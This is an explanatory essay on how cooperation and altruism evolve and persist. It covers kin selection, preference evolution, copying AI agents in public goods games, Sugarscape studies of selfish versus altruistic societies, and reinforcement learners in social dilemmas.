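A bacterium can be an altruist by this definition. A loving parent who goes hungry may not be one if another child survives as a result, because the parent has then probably gained offspring, which makes the act mutually beneficial. Biologists also use "selfish" loosely for anything that raises an individual's own reproductive success, and in that sense the parent is selfish. West and colleagues, for example, describe mutually beneficial cooperation as "favoured by selfish interests".

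West and colleagues think people misuse several terms, including "altruism". Some of the confusion about altruism comes from the period over which we count an act's effects. In 1971 Robert Trivers described animals that take turns helping unrelated companions, and called this reciprocal altruism. But an animal that refused to help would get no help later, so the helper gains over its lifetime. West and colleagues therefore classify reciprocity as mutual benefit, and they report that Hamilton also thought it was misnamed. The players who cooperated under Grim in the last section also belong in the mutual-benefit cell of the table.

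The other cause is the choice of comparison. Some biologists call an act "weakly altruistic" if it leaves the actor worse off than the other members of its group. In West and colleagues' example, two individuals share the product of any cooperation equally, and each unit that one of them invests produces three. A lone cooperator gets back 1.5 units for the 1 it spent, while its partner gets 1.5 for nothing. The cooperator has fallen behind its partner, but it is still half a unit better off than if it had done nothing, so selection can favour it without any altruism in Hamilton's sense. (This is our public goods game with two players and a multiplier of 3, which is too high for a social dilemma.)

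An animal's motive for a behaviour and the reason the behaviour evolved are different explanations, and both can be true. Niko Tinbergen found that black-headed gulls remove eggshells from the nest because they respond to light, frilly-edged objects of the right colour. They evolved to do so because the shells help predators find the chicks. Brain scans suggest that people find it satisfying to punish cheats, but they don't explain why that satisfaction evolved. West and colleagues think that cooperating and punishing usually benefited our ancestors, and that the feelings behind them also operate in laboratory games with strangers, where they don't benefit the player. If so, a person may help a stranger for the stranger's own sake, out of feelings that evolved because they benefited the people who had them.

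### What happens to unconditional cooperators

Suppose the agents in a large population play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent always cooperates or always defects. They meet partners at random, so biologists would call the population well mixed. If a fraction p of the agents cooperate, a cooperator earns 3p on average and a defector earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The defector therefore earns 1 + p more than the cooperator, whatever the value of p.

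Suppose each agent now leaves offspring of its own type in proportion to its payoff. If 1% of the agents defect at the start, defectors are a majority by the ninth generation and over 99% of the population by the thirteenth. The average payoff falls from 2.99 points to almost 1. Every agent is then worse off than the original cooperators were, but a cooperator never leaves more offspring than a defector in the same generation.

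Agents with a strong, fixed concern for others fare no better. In this game, an agent that weights its own payoff below 0.6 cooperates whatever its partner does, so selection affects it like any other unconditional cooperator.

### Hamilton's rule and the five mechanisms

Selection can still favour altruism if the benefits go disproportionately to other altruists. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as

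$$r\,b > c,$$

where c is the number of offspring the actor loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Suppose that a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more. Full sisters have a relatedness of 1/2, so the gene for helping loses 1 and gains 1.5, and it spreads. If the bird helps a half-sister instead (r = 1/4), the gene gains only 0.75 and declines.

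An animal can help mostly its relatives without recognising them. West and colleagues explain that if young animals settle close to home, their neighbours tend to be relatives, so an animal that helps every neighbour will mostly help kin. A gene could also cause both the helping and a visible mark, such as a green beard, that lets its carriers recognise one another.

Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Defectors still take over if r is below 1/3, while cooperators take over if r is above 1/2. Between these values the two types coexist, because cooperators do better than defectors only while cooperators are rare.

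In 2006, the biologist Martin Nowak listed five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve, each with a simple rule. The last column applies his rules to an act in which the actor loses 1 and the recipient gains 3.

| Mechanism | Why cooperators can do well | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | They help relatives, who often carry the same gene | Relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | The one they help can return the favour | Chance of another round above 1/3 |
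| Indirect reciprocity | Others help those with a good reputation | Chance of knowing a partner's reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | They interact only with neighbours and form clusters | Fewer than three neighbours each |
| Group selection | Groups with more cooperators grow and divide faster | More groups than half the maximum group size |

Direct and indirect reciprocity eventually benefit the cooperator, so they are forms of mutual benefit. Researchers disagree about how much the other three mechanisms differ. West and colleagues argue that kin selection, broadly defined, and modern group selection are two ways of analyzing the same process, and that they have given identical answers whenever biologists have applied both to the same problem.

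An older and bolder theory of group selection, proposed by V. C. Wynne-Edwards in 1962, holds that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group, because groups that breed as fast as they can exhaust their food and die out. The collapse of selfish groups is supposed to keep cooperation alive. But a fast breeder that enters a restrained group leaves more offspring than the rest, and its descendants can take over before the group starves. John Maynard Smith calculated in 1976 that the process fails if each group sends out more than one successful migrant. Field studies also found that animals breed at the rate that gives them the most offspring over their lifetimes. So selfish groups may well die out without unselfish ones replacing them.

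Even so, a group's success can make up for what an individual loses by cooperating. In our public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 2, a lone contributor ends with 0.2 units and each free-rider with 1.2. West and colleagues give a formula in which an individual's offspring depend on its share of the group's resources and on how well the whole group does. By their formula, the lone contributor leaves more offspring than a member of a group of ten free-riders only if that group does less than 18% as well as the contributor's. That would take fierce competition between groups. Even then, the free-riders in the contributor's own group would do six times as well as the contributor.

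### Selection on preferences

A gene can hardly specify a move for every situation an animal will meet, so selection may shape what an animal wants and leave it to choose. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied which preferences would survive this process. Their agents maximise their own utility, but their payoffs determine how fast each type spreads. The preferences that emerge give an agent that plays x against a partner that plays y the utility

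$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x).$$

Here π(x, y) is the payoff the agent actually gets, and π(x, x) is what it would get if its partner acted the same way. Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is narrowly self-interested, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did the same.

In our prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets a utility of 3 by cooperating and 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if κ is above 1/2. Against a defector, it gets 3κ by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if κ is above 1/3. Cooperation is therefore dominant when κ is above 1/2, if the agent has to choose one move or the other.

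Such an agent does not exactly care about others, since its partner's payoff appears nowhere in the formula. It will cooperate with a known defector because of what would happen if both cooperated, which is close to what Sen called commitment. This motive also leads to different behaviour from altruism. In Apt and Schäfer's game where the players get nothing unless both choose A, two altruists can both keep choosing B. An agent with any κ above 0 chooses A because the outcome would be better if both did.

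Alger and Weibull's main result is that selection favours the κ that equals σ, the index of assortativity, which is the chance that a rare mutant's partner is also a mutant. σ is 0 if agents meet at random and 1/2 if they interact with their siblings. It may also be positive among people who live near each other or learn from the same teachers.

The reason is fairly simple. A rare mutant that plays x in a population that plays y meets the residents with probability 1 − σ and its own kind with probability σ. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x), which is exactly the utility of an agent with κ = σ. If the residents have this utility, they are already playing the move that would earn a mutant the most, so no mutant can do better. (A mutant that behaves just like the residents does equally well, so the result covers only mutants that behave differently.)

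The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 for κ are the same as those we found for r when each agent always made the same move. If agents can also randomise, as Alger and Weibull allow, siblings with κ = 1/2 in our game would each cooperate two thirds of the time, and only agents with κ of at least 2/3 would always cooperate. This is because a cooperator and a defector together earn 5 points, not much less than the 6 that two cooperators earn, so a moral agent loses little by defecting occasionally.

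If σ is 0, the surviving agents are narrowly self-interested, as earlier economists had found. If σ is positive, other agents outcompete narrowly self-interested ones in many kinds of interaction. But the degree of morality that survives depends on who meets whom, and a little mixing with strangers lowers it.

### When agents can see each other's preferences

Alger and Weibull assume that an agent's type is private and that nobody can choose or leave a partner. They cite a large body of research which finds that selection leads away from payoff maximisation when agents know each other's preferences. For example, suppose two firms compete by deciding how much to produce, and one publicly pays its manager for sales as well as profits. Its rival expects the manager to produce a lot and cuts its own production, so the first firm can earn higher profits than if its manager had cared about profits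 alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, being able to see each other's preferences can help agents with what Sen called an assurance ranking, who want to cooperate only if their partner does. If they recognise each other and expect cooperation, they get 3 points each. Against defectors they defect and get 1, as selfish agents do. They can therefore spread even if they meet partners at random, much as Gauthier's constrained maximisers could. Visible preferences don't help an unconditional altruist, because a selfish partner who can see that it will cooperate still defects and gets 5.

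Visible preferences can also help spiteful agents. Suppose that in a game of chicken, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 1, and mutual defection pays 0. An agent that visibly enjoys beating its partner will always defect, so a payoff maximiser does best to cooperate, and the spiteful agent gets 4. When two spiteful agents meet, both get 0, which limits how far such agents can spread.

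### Copying as a substitute for kinship

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) uses an evolutionary model to study how AI agents might affect cooperation. Each simulated player stands for a person and consists of a probability of cooperating. A population of 1,024 players starts with this probability at 0.5 and evolves for 10,000 generations. Players with higher scores are more likely to leave offspring, and 1% of offspring get a new random probability. Each player is the central player in five games with four others, and only the central player's score counts. Hintze and Adami replaced a fraction ρ of the four others with AI agents and ran 100 populations under each set of conditions.

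In a group of five, contributing is worthwhile for a player only if the multiplier on contributions is at least 5. AI agents that always contributed did not change this threshold, because they raised the central player's payoff by the same amount whether it contributed or free-rode. When players could evolve the AI agents' behaviour separately from their own, they made the agents contribute but kept free-riding themselves.

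Only one policy changed what the players did. When the AI agents copied the central player, a player who contributed could expect 4ρ others to contribute as well. With n players in a group, the threshold for the multiplier k becomes

$$k \geq \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)}.$$

For groups of five, it falls from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the others are copying agents, and to 1.67 if half are. The simulations matched the formula.

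With κ in place of ρ, the same formula gives the condition under which an agent with Alger and Weibull's preferences would contribute. A moral agent acts as if others will do as it does, while a player among copying agents knows that some of them will. The players in the simulation never come to care about others. Hintze and Adami say that cooperating has become the "selfish" thing to do. In Hamilton's terms, it is mutual benefit for a contributor and any player who shares in the gain.

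Two university notices describe the study less carefully than the preprint does. In *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Kish (2026) wrote that AI agents "override natural human greed", although the study had no human participants and its players were as greedy at the end as at the beginning. Michigan State University's *Study asks* reports that letting players control the agents made the situation worse, but in the preprint that policy left the players' own threshold for cooperation unchanged.

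Hintze and Adami acknowledge that real agents could not copy people perfectly. If each agent does the opposite of the central player 10% of the time, the threshold when half the other players are replaced rises from 1.67 to about 1.92, so the mechanism still works with moderate errors. I think a more serious limitation is that the AI agents do not evolve. Someone has to keep them copying, and the players who could control them preferred agents that contributed unconditionally. The study shows how copying agents would affect cooperation, but not that they would survive if their owners could replace them.

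### Evolving to behave well and evolving to care

Philosophers have used similar models to explain morality. In one by Brian Skyrms (1996), pairs of agents divide a cake of ten slices. Each demands 3, 5 or 7 slices, both get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten, and successful demands spread. From most starting points, everyone ends up demanding five. A greedy newcomer who demands seven from these agents gets nothing, so a fair population resists greed without any help from kinship. (A mixture of three agents who demand three for every four who demand seven is also stable. Each averages 3 slices, while a newcomer who demands five averages about 2.1.)

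In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), Volkov defends this programme against two objections. Justin D'Arms complained that the modellers never say what they mean by "morality", and that if people shared fairly only because it benefits them, they would have no need for guilt. J. McKenzie Alexander went further and argued that such models can only explain behaviour, since they would apply equally well to people who punish cheats because they follow a rule for success, without anger or any sense of right and wrong.

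Volkov replies that we can model at least one conception of morality, in which moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Many psychologists describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines us to do. Unfair treatment, for example, triggers anger, which makes us more likely to punish the person responsible. A program can represent this inclination separately from the act, so an agent can have the emotion without acting on it. Volkov admits that the model leaves out what anger feels like, but he thinks the real puzzle is why people have emotions that so often make them act against their own interests.

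As a demonstration, Volkov simulated 200 agents who played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Some agents were capable of anger. They disliked being exploited, sometimes gave up 0.5 to reduce an exploiter's payoff by 2, and got satisfaction from doing so. With one set of parameter values, cooperators capable of anger coexisted with emotionless ones. With another, all the surviving agents were capable of anger, but some of them defected. Volkov counts this second population as completely moral because he defines morality by what influences agents, not by what they do.

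He calls the model "woefully bad" as an account of anger, and its results depend on a questionable choice to include angry agents' satisfaction in their payoffs. In the first set of values, an exploited agent that punishes gets 1.5, while an emotionless victim gets 1. Without satisfaction, the punisher would get only 0.5. Agents appear to switch types by comparing payoffs that include these feelings, so anger may spread partly because it is satisfying. To explain how materially harmful emotions survive, one has to show that they also bring some material advantage, for example by making exploiters cooperate.

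Still, Volkov's distinction is useful here because selection can preserve cooperation among agents who care only about their own payoff, as it does among the players with copying agents. It can also preserve a concern for fairness in agents who often defect. The survival of cooperation in a population is therefore not by itself evidence that concern for others has survived.

### Doing well and resisting invasion

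When all members of a population value each other's payoffs as much as their own, they always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and earn 3 points each, the highest average any population can earn in this game. A narrowly selfish agent that joins them defects and earns 5 points in every meeting. If payoffs determine who multiplies and partners meet at random, the selfish agent's descendants take over.

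In a population of defectors, by contrast, members earn only one point each, but a lone altruist who arrives gets 0 and disappears. How well a population serves its members therefore doesn't determine how well it resists invasion. Simulations in which every agent is equally selfish, as in some Sugarscape studies, can show how well each population does when left alone. To find out whether it would last, researchers have to add a few agents of another kind and let the more successful ones multiply.

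Invasion by selfish agents is a danger only where successful kinds of agent become more common. A warehouse owner can fill the warehouse with robots that care about total output, and no selfish robot will appear unless somebody builds one. On an open network, people copy or buy whichever agent earns them the most, so selection operates even though no agent has offspring. To survive there, agents that care about everyone will need some way to interact mainly with each other or to treat selfish agents differently.

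## Do simulated societies of selfish agents die out?

Kremer-Herman and Gupta ran the Sugarscape simulation more than 10,000 times to see whether selfish societies survive when left alone, giving every agent in a run the same degree of selfishness. *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (2024) reports that both purely selfish and purely selfless societies are "doomed to fail".

In the Sugarscape studies, "collapse" means the population goes extinct. An agent with a selfishness factor of 1 is narrowly self-interested, and an agent with a lower factor has other-regarding preferences. The small calculations are ours unless we cite a source.

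### Life in Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced Sugarscape in 1996 to see what social patterns would emerge from agents that follow simple rules. The world is a grid, and an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Its cells hold sugar and spice, which grow back after agents take them. Each agent has a metabolism, the amount of sugar and spice it uses at every step, and dies if it cannot supply that amount. It can see and travel only a limited distance.

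*Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023) describes the version of Sugarscape that the two wrote and later used to study greed. Neighbouring agents of a suitable age can have offspring if they have enough resources. Agents can lend to one another at interest and trade sugar for spice, always on terms that give neither side a profit. When an agent dies, its wealth and debts usually go to its offspring. Agents also catch diseases from their neighbours. Each agent belongs to a tribe and can kill members of other tribes and take what they own.

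The original Sugarscape agents are greedy. At each step, they go to the cell that offers them the most sugar and spice.

### How an agent scores a move

Kremer-Herman and Gupta replaced this rule with one based on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged acts by the total pleasure and pain they cause. The new rule determines only where an agent moves, but this affects what it can gather, whom it fights, and which agents it can trade or have offspring with. For each possible move, an agent does the following:

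1. It finds the agents that the move would affect most, including itself.
2. It estimates the happiness that each of them would gain or lose.
3. It multiplies its own happiness by its selfishness factor s, and everyone else's by 1 − s.
4. It adds up the results and divides by the size of its neighbourhood.

The agent then makes the move with the highest score. Suppose an agent with four neighbours can take a rich cell that its neighbours need, take a poorer cell that nobody else wants, or go hungry so that the neighbours can eat. We leave out the division in step 4 because it is the same for all three moves.

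| Move | Agent's own change | Neighbours' total change | Score at s = 1 | Score at s = 0.5 | Score at s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the rich cell | +10 | −12 | **10** | −1 | −12 |
| Take the poorer cell | +2 | 0 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| Go hungry | −5 | +4 | −5 | −0.5 | **4** |

The egoist takes the rich cell, the altruist goes hungry, and the agent that weights everyone equally takes the poorer cell. Kremer-Herman and Gupta call this last agent a utilitarian.

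"Happiness" is a misleading word for what the agents are adding up. Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, explain that it stands for the sugar and spice an agent would gain from a move. It is therefore a forecast of the agent's payoff. Their formula is

$$h = cp\,\big[\,e(i+d) + \gamma\,e_f(i_f+d_f)\,\big].$$

The first part inside the brackets is the immediate gain, calculated from three of Bentham's categories: extent, intensity and duration. The second part is the same calculation for the expected future gain, which counts half as much because γ is set to 0.5. The factors c and p adjust for how certain the gain is and how soon it will come. Friendship, health and remorse do not appear in the formula.

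An agent considers the risk of retaliation before it kills, which may deter it, but it is not far-sighted in the sense we have been using. The published rule doesn't make it treat others according to their past behavior. The software records whom each agent has traded with and lent to, but Kremer-Herman and Gupta wrote in 2023 that they were not yet using these records. An egoist in Sugarscape therefore can't play tit for tat or earn a good reputation.

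### Which societies died out

Each run began with 250 agents and lasted up to 5,000 steps. Since no agent could live longer than 100 steps, a society had to last at least 50 generations to reach the end. Kremer-Herman and Gupta used 100 random starting conditions and ran each with 101 values of s, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01. All the agents in a run had the same s.

| Selfishness factor s | Died out | Survived without growing | Grew |
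|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.01 to 0.49 | 1.0–1.8% | 0% | 98.2–99.0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 to 0.80 | 1.0–1.8% | 0–0.2% | 98.2–99.0% |
| 0.81 to 0.85 | 5.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 21.0% | 1.8% | 77.2% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 56.0% | 1.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | 66.7% | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| 1 | 62% | 2% | 36% |

(The ranges in the second and fourth rows come from averages over groups of four or five values of s.)

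No society died out when s was exactly 0.5, but the study gives little reason to think this value is special. If the true extinction rate there were 1.2%, as it was for several nearby groups, 100 runs would still include no extinctions about 30% of the time. The more striking result is that s made little difference between 0.01 and 0.80.

The "80% greedy" agents (s = 0.8) that do well in Sugarscape are also less selfish than they sound. If an agent's action affects four neighbours, each weighted at 0.2, it gives them together as much weight as it gives itself, so it would score 0.5 on the divided scale. At s = 0.9 an agent values its own payoff nine times as much as any one neighbour's, and at 0.95 nineteen times as much. Societies started to die out in large numbers only when agents were this selfish.

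### Self-sacrifice and killing

Kremer-Herman and Gupta explain the extinctions at each end of the scale differently. They say that altruists defer to their neighbours even when doing so kills the altruist. According to Kremer-Herman and colleagues, an altruist often dies by voluntarily starving or by moving within reach of an agent that will attack it, sometimes just to spare others a mild inconvenience. A little self-interest is supposed to prevent these deaths by letting an agent overrule such trivial complaints.

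I doubt that this is the whole explanation. At s = 0.01 an agent still gives each neighbour's payoff 99 times the weight of its own, so it should give way in nearly every conflict, and in the example above it would go hungry just as the pure altruist does. But the two agents differ when a move affects nobody else. In that case, a cell full of food and a bare cell both score 0 at s = 0, so the altruist has no reason to feed itself, while at s = 0.01 the full cell scores higher. Depending on how the program breaks ties, many altruists may starve without helping anyone. This would fit Kremer-Herman and Gupta's remark that altruists sacrifice themselves even when no other agent benefits. One could test this by running the simulation with altruists that use their own payoff only to break ties.

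When selfish societies die out, Kremer-Herman and Gupta blame killing and the plunder of the richest cells. Every society loses many agents at the start, because the program scatters them at random and some land where there is little food. Egoists respond by killing their neighbours for their possessions. The researchers call this the "murderous period", and they found that selfish societies usually survived it only if the starting conditions were favourable.

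Their figures on deaths combine starvation and combat, so we cannot tell how many agents died in combat. An experiment in *Replacing Sugarscape* suggests that egoists can survive in a simpler world. Kremer-Herman and Gupta gave the original greedy agents a shorter fertile period, recreating an example from Epstein and Axtell's book that appears before combat is introduced. The population swung up and down at first but was roughly stable after three generations. They tried 20 more starting conditions, and found similar behaviour in 16 and no large swings in the other four. But when Kremer-Herman and colleagues put agents with the same greedy rule in a world with combat, tribes and disease, more than half of the societies died out. Greed alone cannot explain these extinctions, because the agents were equally greedy in both worlds. Combat is a plausible cause, but disease may also have contributed,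 since sickness wiped out two of 20 greedy societies in another experiment in *Replacing Sugarscape*.

### Agents that adjust their selfishness

A follow-up study, *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (Kremer-Herman and Jiang, 2025), lets each agent change its own s. At the end of its turn, an agent works out how many steps it could survive on the food it has. If this number has fallen since its last turn, the agent becomes more selfish, raising s by 0.01. Otherwise, it becomes more generous, lowering s by 0.01.

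Kremer-Herman and Jiang used 200 starting conditions to compare societies with a fixed s to societies whose s began at the same value but could change.

| Starting s | Fixed or adaptive | Died out | Survived without growing | Grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | Fixed | 83 | 10 | 107 |
| 0 (altruist) | Adaptive | 61 | 1 | 138 |
| 0.5 (utilitarian) | Fixed | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.5 (utilitarian) | Adaptive | 13 | 0 | 187 |
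| 1 (egoist) | Fixed | 89 | 1 | 110 |
| 1 (egoist) | Adaptive | 26 | 1 | 173 |

Egoists benefited most from the ability to adapt. They became more generous during the murderous period, the harshest part of the run, when their average s fell steeply. It then rose again and settled near 0.52. Kremer-Herman and Jiang explain that the relatively few survivors collected a lot of food, which improved their prospects and so lowered their s. An agent could therefore become more generous after killing a neighbour and taking its food. An agent that starts at s = 1 needs 20 such reductions in s to reach 0.8, the level below which extinction was rare in the earlier study.

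The same mechanism harmed the adaptive utilitarians, who also became less selfish at the start. Thirteen of their societies died out, while none of the fixed utilitarians' societies did.

Kremer-Herman and Jiang take 0.52 as a sign that the egoists had found nearly the ideal balance. This seems too generous, because adaptive altruists followed the same rule and settled at about 0.25. If the rule led agents towards one best value, both groups should have ended up near it. The averages also include a zero for every extinct society. Without these zeros, they would be about 0.60 for the former egoists and 0.36 for the former altruists.

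The deaths among the adaptive altruists are also hard to explain. Their average s rose to about 0.05 in the murderous period, and Kremer-Herman and Jiang think it needed to rise further. But in the 2024 study, societies with s fixed between 0.01 and 0.05 almost always survived. Many of the adaptive altruists may still have been at exactly 0 when the average was 0.05, since each one goes back to 0 once its prospects stop getting worse. If s = 0 is dangerous because agents at that value have no reason to feed themselves, those agents could account for many of the deaths.

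Kremer-Herman and Jiang also report the agents' happiness, a score based on family, friendships, health, wealth and remorse after killing. The fixed utilitarians had the highest average, slightly above 2 out of 4. The agents chose their moves using a different quantity, so an egoist could lose a point through remorse without having considered it beforehand.

### Are selfish societies doomed?

Purely egoist societies often grow, so "doomed" is too strong a word for them. In the 2024 study, 36% ended with more agents than they started with, and in the 2025 study, 55% did (110 out of 200). Between the two studies, the extinction rate fell from 62% to 44.5% for egoists and from 67% to 41.5% for altruists. I doubt that chance alone explains differences this large. The studies used different releases of the software, so details of the program may matter a good deal.

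An egoist society that gets through its violent beginning will probably last. When Kremer-Herman and colleagues extended their runs from 5,000 to 50,000 steps, the results hardly changed.

A society can survive without its agents living well or cooperating. In highly selfish societies, the median of the average age at death was about 20 steps, although agents could live for 60 to 100 if nothing killed them. The surviving agents were wealthier on average than agents in utilitarian societies, partly because so many poorer agents had died. Selfish societies that survived also had a wide gap between rich and poor. None of the studies directly measures whether cooperation persists, so we can't say how many of the surviving societies were cooperative in our sense.

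The 2024 experiment also doesn't test whether generous societies can resist invasion by egoists. Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists with utilitarians, using 500 starting conditions. Societies that started with at least 40% utilitarians grew more than half the time, and those that started with 60% grew about three quarters of the time. But they report how whole societies fared, not which kind of agent left more descendants. If children inherit their parents' decision rule, the success of societies that started with at least 80% utilitarians is some evidence that egoists don't take over rapidly.

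These mixed societies show that a society's average selfishness does not determine whether it grows. A population of 40% utilitarians and 60% egoists has an average s of 0.8, yet it grew only a little more than half the time, while nearly all societies grew when every agent had an s of about 0.8. A minority of considerate agents apparently cannot make up for a majority that gives its neighbours no weight.

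Another problem is that Kremer-Herman and Gupta explicitly do not distinguish greed from self-interest. Under the formula, an agent with s = 1 cares only about its own payoff, but it also always prefers a larger payoff, however much it already has. An agent that gathered only the food it needed and then left its neighbours alone could be just as narrowly self-interested. Once well fed, it would have little reason to kill anyone, so a society of such agents might do much better than the egoists in these studies.

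### Greedy agents that learn to be satisfied

Carlos Roca and Dirk Helbing studied agents that can be satisfied with their payoff. *Cooperation vs. Competition* (Dambrot, 2011) reports that the agents play public goods games with their neighbours on a grid. Each agent compares its payoff with an aspiration level, which depends on its experience and a trait called greediness. Agents can change both their location and their behaviour. They know nothing about how others behave, and the model has no reputation, punishment or forecasts. In this model, "collapse" would mean a breakdown of cooperation.

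In one simulation, all the players started as defectors at random locations. Over time, many began to cooperate and gathered in groups. Most were eventually satisfied, so they rarely moved or changed their behaviour. Roca and Helbing found that moderate greed can produce this result.

A simpler version of our public goods game, with ten players and a multiplier of 2, shows why moderation might help. Suppose each player is satisfied with 1.5 units and tries something else only when it gets less.

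- If nobody contributes, each player gets 1 unit and is dissatisfied, so the players start to change their behaviour.
- If everyone contributes, each gets 2 units and has no reason to change, although any one of them could get 2.8 by free-riding.

Players who wanted 2.5 units would be dissatisfied even when everyone contributed. Players who wanted only 0.9 would be content when nobody did. (At 1.5, a group of eight contributors and two free-riders is also stable, because the contributors get 1.6 each, so moderate greed does not guarantee full cooperation.)

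These players are narrowly self-interested, because we could give each one a utility that depends only on its own payoff, 1 when that payoff is high enough and 0 when it is not. But they do not try to maximise their payoff, so they may pass up a profitable chance to free-ride. Roca says cooperation is hard to explain if people strongly optimise or imitate others, and easier to explain if they are content with a certain amount.

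Both lines of research seem to favour moderate greed, but neither result confirms the other, because greed means something different in each. In Sugarscape, greed is the weight an agent gives itself compared with its neighbours, so moderately greedy agents are partly altruistic. In Roca and Helbing's model, greed concerns how much an agent wants for itself, and moderately greedy agents need not care about anyone else.

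The selfish agents can also do different things. An egoist in Sugarscape can kill a neighbour and keep its food. In a public goods game, the worst a defector can do is contribute nothing, and a player who is doing badly can try another location.

Mobility can also help defectors escape punishment, but a satisfied player has no reason to move. Roca says stable cooperation requires cooperators to interact mostly with each other, the same condition that allows altruism to evolve. In his model, this can happen without any player recognising a cooperator, because players respond only to how well they themselves are doing.

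*The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (2009) describes an earlier model of cooperation among mobile agents that also uses no reputation or inherited behaviour. Its agents test several nearby locations by interacting with the agents there, then move to the one that seems best. At least when choosing a location, they don't settle for one that is just good enough.

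Roca acknowledged that a model can only show what follows from its assumptions. He wanted more evidence about how people actually make decisions in social dilemmas, and he expected that they do not all decide in the same way.

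## What happens when selfish agents learn by trial and error?

Sugarscape's programmers wrote their agents' rules by hand, whereas a learning agent starts with random behaviour and works out its own rules from experience, so nobody decides in advance whether it will cooperate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. Researchers call such agents selfish or self-interested when each learns from its own reward alone. This is narrow self-interest if the reward is the agent's payoff. "Collapse" below means a breakdown of cooperation or, in games where agents live off apples that regrow, the exhaustion of the apples.

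One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step the agent corrects the estimate, using the reward r it has just received and its best estimate for the next situation s′:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here η sets the size of the correction and δ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one in case it turns out better. In games with too many situations to list, a neural network calculates the estimates.

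### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner treats other agents as part of its environment. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, give two reasons why this often leads to poor results. A game may have many equilibria, and learners frequently settle on a poor one. The other agents are also learning, so the environment keeps changing, but standard methods assume that it stays the same.

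Suppose Row and Column play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each starts by cooperating at random half the time. Each averages 3 points a round when it defects and 1.5 when it cooperates, so both learn to defect more.

Column might learn to cooperate if Row reciprocated by cooperating more often after Column had cooperated. But with both cooperating half the time, Row's probability of cooperating would have to be at least 43 percentage points higher after Column cooperates than after Column defects. At the start there is no difference, and Row has no incentive to create one, because Column is not yet responding to anything Row does. Row gains equally by cooperating less after either move, so it lowers both probabilities together. Once both players always defect, a player who tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1 and learns not to do it again. The folk theorem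 guarantees that cooperative equilibria exist if the players are patient enough, but not that learners will find one.

### The same selfishness in different worlds

In most real dilemmas, people have to learn how to cooperate, and cooperating may take many steps. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two video games to study this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In a sequential social dilemma, agents act over many steps, and the total rewards from cooperative and uncooperative ways of playing have the pattern of a social dilemma.

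In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. When apples were scarce or removals were long, the agents learned to fire often. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone, since one agent could not have collected all the apples by itself.

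In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are that close. The wolves made more joint captures when this bonus was bigger or the distance was greater. Some wolves met before hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

When Leibo and colleagues matched cooperative and uncooperative agents against each other and recorded their rewards, most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and prisoner's dilemmas also appeared in Wolfpack. A payoff table would therefore treat the two games as alike. But changing the agents' learning abilities affected them differently:

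| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More firing at the rival | More joint hunting |
| More weight on future rewards | More firing at the rival | More hunting alone |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less firing at the rival | More joint hunting |

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because larger networks made selfish agents better at whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering that was defection, which requires aiming at a moving rival, and in Wolfpack it was cooperation, which requires the wolves to coordinate.

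The result for future rewards is more surprising, because patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, the likely explanation is that removing a rival brings more apples only later, when the agent has them to itself. Patience helps cooperation if a player expects its partner to punish defection, but independent learners take future rewards into account without reasoning about how others will respond.

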